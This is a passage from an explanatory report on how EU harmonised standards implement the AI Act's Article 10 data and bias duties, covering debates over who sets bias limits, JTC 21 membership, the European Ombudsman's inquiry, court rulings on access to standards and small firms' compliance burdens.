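| 2(h) Gaps and shortcomings | Partly | Yes | Partly | Finding unlisted gaps takes expertise |
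| 3 Relevant | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Someone must first define relevance for the task |
| 3 Sufficiently representative | Partly | For larger groups | Partly | It needs named groups, a limit and reliable population figures |
| 3 Free of errors, as far as possible | Partly | Yes | Partly | Facts have a true value to check, recruiters' judgements do not |
| 3 Complete, as far as possible | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Blanks are countable, but missing variables are not |
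| 3 Appropriate statistical properties | No | Unclear | No | Nobody has named the properties |
| 4 Setting of use | Partly | Mostly | Partly | Checking the list of differences takes local knowledge |

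## What is lost between the law and the standard

A standard can settle part of the meaning of most duties in Article 10, but someone still has to judge the rest. Critics of the EU's approach object to who makes those judgements, how the process affects individual protection, who takes part in drafting the standards and who can read them. Small companies worry more about getting guidance they can use.

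### Who decides how much inequality is acceptable

If the recruitment tool shortlists women half as often as men, somebody has to decide whether that is tolerable, and the legislators did not do so in Article 10. In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) examined the Commission's first proposal and concluded that standardisation was "arguably where the real rule-making" would occur, because a provider can follow a standard instead of interpreting the law. They also warned that lobbying, which they considered common in standards bodies, could make parts of the standards quite different from the legal requirements.

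According to *Standardised bias?*, a committee can answer such a question alone, though it arguably lacks the legitimacy to do so. It can instead seek agreement among groups with different interests, but that may be impossible while specialists still disagree about how to detect and reduce bias. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which interviewed experts involved in the drafting, expects a gap to remain, with neither the Act nor the standards likely to answer the difficult legal and political questions.

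Definitions can also contain value judgements. An anonymous expert quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025), who works on both the international and the European committee, said the ISO/IEC definition of risk would have let companies "balance off profit against human rights". The expert said nobody on the international committee challenged the definition until JTC 21 considered it for use in regulation.

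Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the University of Oxford have proposed a way to avoid the dilemma, which they call "ethical disclosure by default". Standards would set minimum requirements for testing, documentation and public reporting, but leave decisions about ethical limits to people closer to the system's use. In the recruitment example, a standard could specify how to calculate the ratio of women's to men's shortlisting rates and require the provider to publish it. An employer and its staff representatives could then decide whether a ratio of 0.5 was acceptable.

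This proposal would stop the provider from choosing a measure that makes its tool look fair, and it suits a committee that is better at designing tests than at settling political disputes. But New York City has tried something similar, and few employers published audits. An employer might also accept a ratio of 0.5 because the tool saves money. The proposal would protect applicants better if the figures went to somebody with a reason to object and the power to act, such as an equality body.

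Defenders of the EU's approach reply that the committee does not have the final say. The Commission can refuse to cite a standard, and it has already ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17. It told the Ombudsman that its February 2025 review of the drafts had found problems with their level of detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The power to refuse is a real check but a limited one, because the Commission could reject a standard that allowed a gap of 20 percentage points but couldn't simply change the figure to 10, and a refusal would prolong the wait for a standard.

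The Commission could write the figure itself in common specifications. Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw recommend this route for digital standards that attract significant political disagreement, according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. Yeung cites JTC 21's work on high-risk AI as a good example of standards that need a more open and publicly accountable process.

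Representatives of the member states would vote on common specifications, so citizens would know better whom to hold responsible. But the Act allows common specifications only after standardisation has failed in one of several specified ways. In February 2026 the Commission was not planning any, though it said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps left by late standards. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Commission officials would probably know no better than JTC 21 whether 10 or 15 points was the right limit, but they would have a stronger mandate to choose.

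The courts are the other safeguard, because they still interpret the Act. A judge could decide that a tool breached Article 10 even though its provider had followed a cited standard. However, somebody would first have to bring a case, probably after the tool had been in use for years, and a judgment on recruitment might settle little about credit scoring. The Commission and the courts can therefore correct a bad limit, but neither guarantees that an accountable body will choose the limit in the first place.

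### Duties to people and duties to keep a process

Equality law gives a woman who suffers discrimination a legal claim. Article 10 instead gives the provider duties about how it handles data, and a standard divides those duties into steps. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a longtime participant in standard-setting, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a company could "tick all the boxes" and "the harm may still be there". Sebastian Hallensleben, then chair of JTC 21, also acknowledged that focusing on process tends to make outcomes harder to enforce. A recruitment provider that recorded the gap in shortlisting rates and changed nothing could still give an authority complete documentation.

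This loss is only partly due to the standards, because legislators had already chosen to regulate AI through product safety law, which places duties on manufacturers. Gornet and Maxwell (2024), in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards*, describe harmonised standards as a long-established tool in product safety law. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that the AI Act is the first law to use them to protect fundamental rights. A laboratory can measure how easily a toy catches fire, but it has no comparable test for whether a recruiter treated someone fairly.

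Still, an authority can enforce a process before anyone is harmed. A woman rejected by the tool cannot recognise the bias from her own case, because the tool also rejects 65% of men. An inspector who sees the provider's calculations can notice it before the first sale. If 10,000 women applied through the tool in its first year, it would shortlist 1,750 of them, instead of 3,500 at the men's rate. A court judgment several years later would do little for most of the women who missed out.

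*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* likewise argues that risk management and reproducible technical checks can provide stable evidence of conformity, even when people are uncertain about the model and data. Whether they do depends on what the process includes. An inspector can check a shortlisting ratio that the provider must calculate by a fixed method, but has little to check if the provider only has to "consider" bias. Early enforcement also depends on an authority asking for the file, since most providers assess their own systems.

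### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources and identified 143 people who apparently took part:

| Group | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

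Corporations and consultancies made up 55% of the members on Corporate Europe Observatory's list. Over half of the corporate representatives came from European companies and nearly a quarter from American ones. The organization acknowledged that its list was incomplete and that it couldn't confirm every membership. The Commission had told it that more than 200 experts were involved.

JTC 21's own survey in spring 2025 appears to contradict this. According to the Commission, the survey found that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. ETUC reports that 146 of 195 eligible participants responded and cautions that the responses may not be fully representative.

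Both counts could be correct. If the survey classed consultants as independents, everyone in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample except the 54 corporate representatives might count as non-industry. That would be 89 of 143 people, or 62%. Consultants do not have to publicly disclose whose interests they represent, so outsiders cannot tell which classification is fairer.

The 49 people who did not respond could also change the result. A bare majority of the respondents would be 74 people. If all 49 nonrespondents worked in industry, those 74 would be only 38% of the eligible participants.

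Head counts do not fully measure influence either. A multinational can join the national standards body in every country where it has a branch. An anonymous expert told Corporate Europe Observatory an anecdote about people from seven countries who expressed very similar opinions and turned out to have the same line manager. A former employee of the European Consumer Organisation also described experts from the same company supporting each other through different national delegations. An officer on one national committee estimated that about 20 people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the standards.

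Trade unions face a different problem, because ETUC, the organisation that represents workers, can take part in standards work but cannot vote. The same applies to the three other organisations with special status under EU law, which represent consumers, small businesses and environmental interests. All four can send experts to any working group, comment on drafts and publish an opinion for those voting to read. CEN and CENELEC's slides on the four, *Annex III Organizations* (2026), present the opinion as an extra right. In the same slides, ETUC calls it "nice to have" but with "limited teeth" and rarely uses it.

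ETUC also describes standardisation as "pay to play". Unlike a company, a union can't recover the costs of taking part by selling products that meet the standard, so it needs funding. ETUC has the equivalent of 3.6 full-time staff to oversee its work on standards in every field, including face masks and wind turbines. Its experts on technical committees number about 14 to 17, too few to place one in each of the 34 national bodies that vote. The EU contributes an average of €366,000 a year to ETUC's work on standards, and AI is only part of that work.

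The Commission replies that drafting requires technical expertise from industry and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also points out that Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and Equinet, a network of national equality bodies, also takes part.

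A January 2026 agreement with the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights could bring in more expertise on discrimination. The agency has already studied high-risk AI in areas such as employment, interviewing providers, deployers and experts. According to ETUC's newsletter, the agency's report shows that an approach based on fundamental rights is feasible. But the agency can advise the committee and cannot vote, and neither it nor the unions can speak for every applicant whom a tool might reject.

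Evidence suggests that large companies can afford to take part in more places and for longer, which gives them an advantage when experts settle much of a draft in meetings. The evidence that companies outnumber everyone else on JTC 21 is weaker, and the available figures do not prove it. Changes to the procedure can increase the advantage of large companies. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith reports heated debates among the experts over working methods and participation rules, with speed set against the quality of the standards.

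### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In its complaint to the European Ombudsman, Corporate Europe Observatory asked that the Commission publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, and give access to minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry, case 1974/2025/MIK, on 26 September 2025. In her opening letter, Anjinho (2025) asked the Commission how it monitored the drafting. She also decided to inspect some of the Commission's documents.

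The complainant wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude companies that provide AI systems and much of the necessary expertise. That is a good reason not to ban experts with conflicts of interest, but it does little to justify withholding their employers' names. JTC 21 could let an engineer from a recruitment software company help write a bias test and still publish the name of that company.

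The two sides also quoted the committee's code of conduct differently. Corporate Europe Observatory presented it as a commitment never to reveal other participants' identity or affiliation. In the version the Commission quoted, the restriction applies when someone uses information that is not in the official minutes, and participants can consent to disclosure. The rule is narrower than the complaint suggested, but it still doesn't give the public a list of members.

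On 30 April 2026 the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, asked for a meeting with the Commission. In her letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she accepted that the Commission had clarified its monitoring. She still wanted to know whether it had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies, and how it would handle requests for documents about the drafting.

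Anjinho closed the case on 25 November without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. It was also working to increase civil society's participation.

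Two days later, the European Ombudsman announced the outcome under a headline describing a request for the Commission to enhance transparency, which readers could mistake for a finding against the Commission. Anjinho encouraged the Commission to use its existing means to make standards bodies more open, and she added suggestions. These are not binding, so JTC 21's membership may remain confidential.

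### Access to the text

People who want to know what "sufficiently representative" means in practice may eventually have to read a standard. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and working drafts are confidential. Two Court of Justice judgments have changed the legal position for only some of these texts.

The first, *James Elliott Construction* (2016), arose from a dispute over stone used under a building in Dublin. The stone contained a mineral that swelled and damaged the building. An Irish court asked whether the Court of Justice could interpret the harmonised standard for such material. The Court said it could, because the standard formed part of EU law even though a private body had written it. However, the presumption that came with the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding whether the stone was of adequate quality under the sales contract.

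In its judgment, the court also stressed that the Commission had to monitor the drafting in detail and check the final standards. The Commission says it responded by developing a guide to standardisation, revising its template for requests and giving its officials instructions for checking standards. It also moved citations of standards from the notices section of the Official Journal to the legislation section.

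The second case began in 2018, when the Commission refused to give two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, copies of standards on toy safety. The EU's General Court upheld the refusal in 2021, but the Court of Justice overturned it on 5 March 2024. According to the Court's press release, reproduced by IEU Monitoring (2024), the standards' legal effects made them part of EU law, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them.

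The Court's Advocate General, who advises the judges, had proposed excluding copyright in harmonised standards, but the Court did not abolish it. CEN and CENELEC welcomed this in *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024). A person may therefore have a right to obtain a standard from the Commission but not to republish it.

ISO and IEC sued the Commission in December 2024, arguing that it should have consulted them and assessed separately whether the public interest required disclosure of international standards (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case T-631/24*, 2025). The dispute matters for AI because, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, over a third of the standards under development in JTC 21 closely resembled ISO/IEC texts.

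In April 2026 the Court of Justice ruled on ISO standards for measuring cigarette emissions that an EU directive refers to. According to IBF Solutions' summary, the judgment requires effective, free access to such standards. Clarke-Williams (2026) writes in *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* that the EU would be responsible for the costs. It is less clear what happens when a law relies on a harmonised standard that refers to an ISO standard. If the future dataset standard referred readers to ISO/IEC 5259-2 for its formulas, free access to the dataset standard alone might not be enough to carry out the tests.

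The Commission accepts that standards form part of EU law once it has cited them, so the public interest in disclosure should now extend to EN 18286. It opposes releasing drafts, agendas and minutes, arguing that they have no legal effect and that their release would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Anjinho pointed out in her April letter that the Court had not decided whether an overriding public interest could also justify releasing documents about the drafting.

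The Commission's distinction makes legal sense, but it delays public access. Suppose JTC 21 limited gaps in representation to 15 points. An applicants' group could object during the public enquiry, but without the minutes it might not learn why the committee had rejected 10 points or who had argued against it. After citation, the group could obtain the final text, but by then it would need a national government or the European Parliament to take up its objection. There may be good reason to keep early discussions private, since experts can change their minds more easily when nobody quotes them, but there is much less reason to withhold a finished decision and the arguments behind it.

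### What small companies say they need

Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, interviewed 23 European organisations that develop AI, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. They focused mainly on how start-ups and small firms were coping with the planned standards. The main loss for these firms might be the clear instructions that standards were meant to provide.

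A company typically needs 6 to 12 months to implement one technical standard, according to a study summarised in the OECD's *Making digital regulation work*. At the time, CEN and CENELEC were considering about 35 standards for the Act, a number the Commission had criticised, and some of them referred to one another. Most providers wouldn't need all 35, but even finding out which ones apply takes time, and a small firm may have nobody to do it.

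These interviews took place before legislators postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so the deadlines they discuss are out of date. They also can't show how useful the finished standards will be, and companies have an interest in asking for more time. But the postponement may not solve the problem for data. If the Commission cites the bias standard in mid-September 2027 and the recruitment provider needs six months to implement it, the provider will finish in mid-March 2028, more than three months after its duties begin.

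Disputes between larger organisations can add to the delay. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that a disagreement over using ISO/IEC 42001 held up work on the quality management standard for more than a year. During that time, multinationals could argue for the text they preferred, while small providers had to plan without knowing what the standard would require.

More detailed standards would not necessarily be easier to use. Because bias depends heavily on context, *Standardised bias?* predicts that standards bodies would need to produce many documents to help providers in different situations. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues similarly suggest that standards for specific tasks could address questions that general standards avoid. A recruitment standard might replace much of the legal advice a small provider needs, but a provider faced with a dozen overlapping documents could need more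 advice.

Small firms' need for clarity also conflicts with the objection to engineers making value judgements. A fixed limit of 15 points would be cheap to check, while a duty to choose and justify a limit could require a statistician and a lawyer. If the two together cost €50,000, a company that sells the tool to 500 employers would spend €100 per customer, and one with ten customers would spend €5,000. Leaving the limit open may be appropriate for a committee without a political mandate, but it favours large providers.
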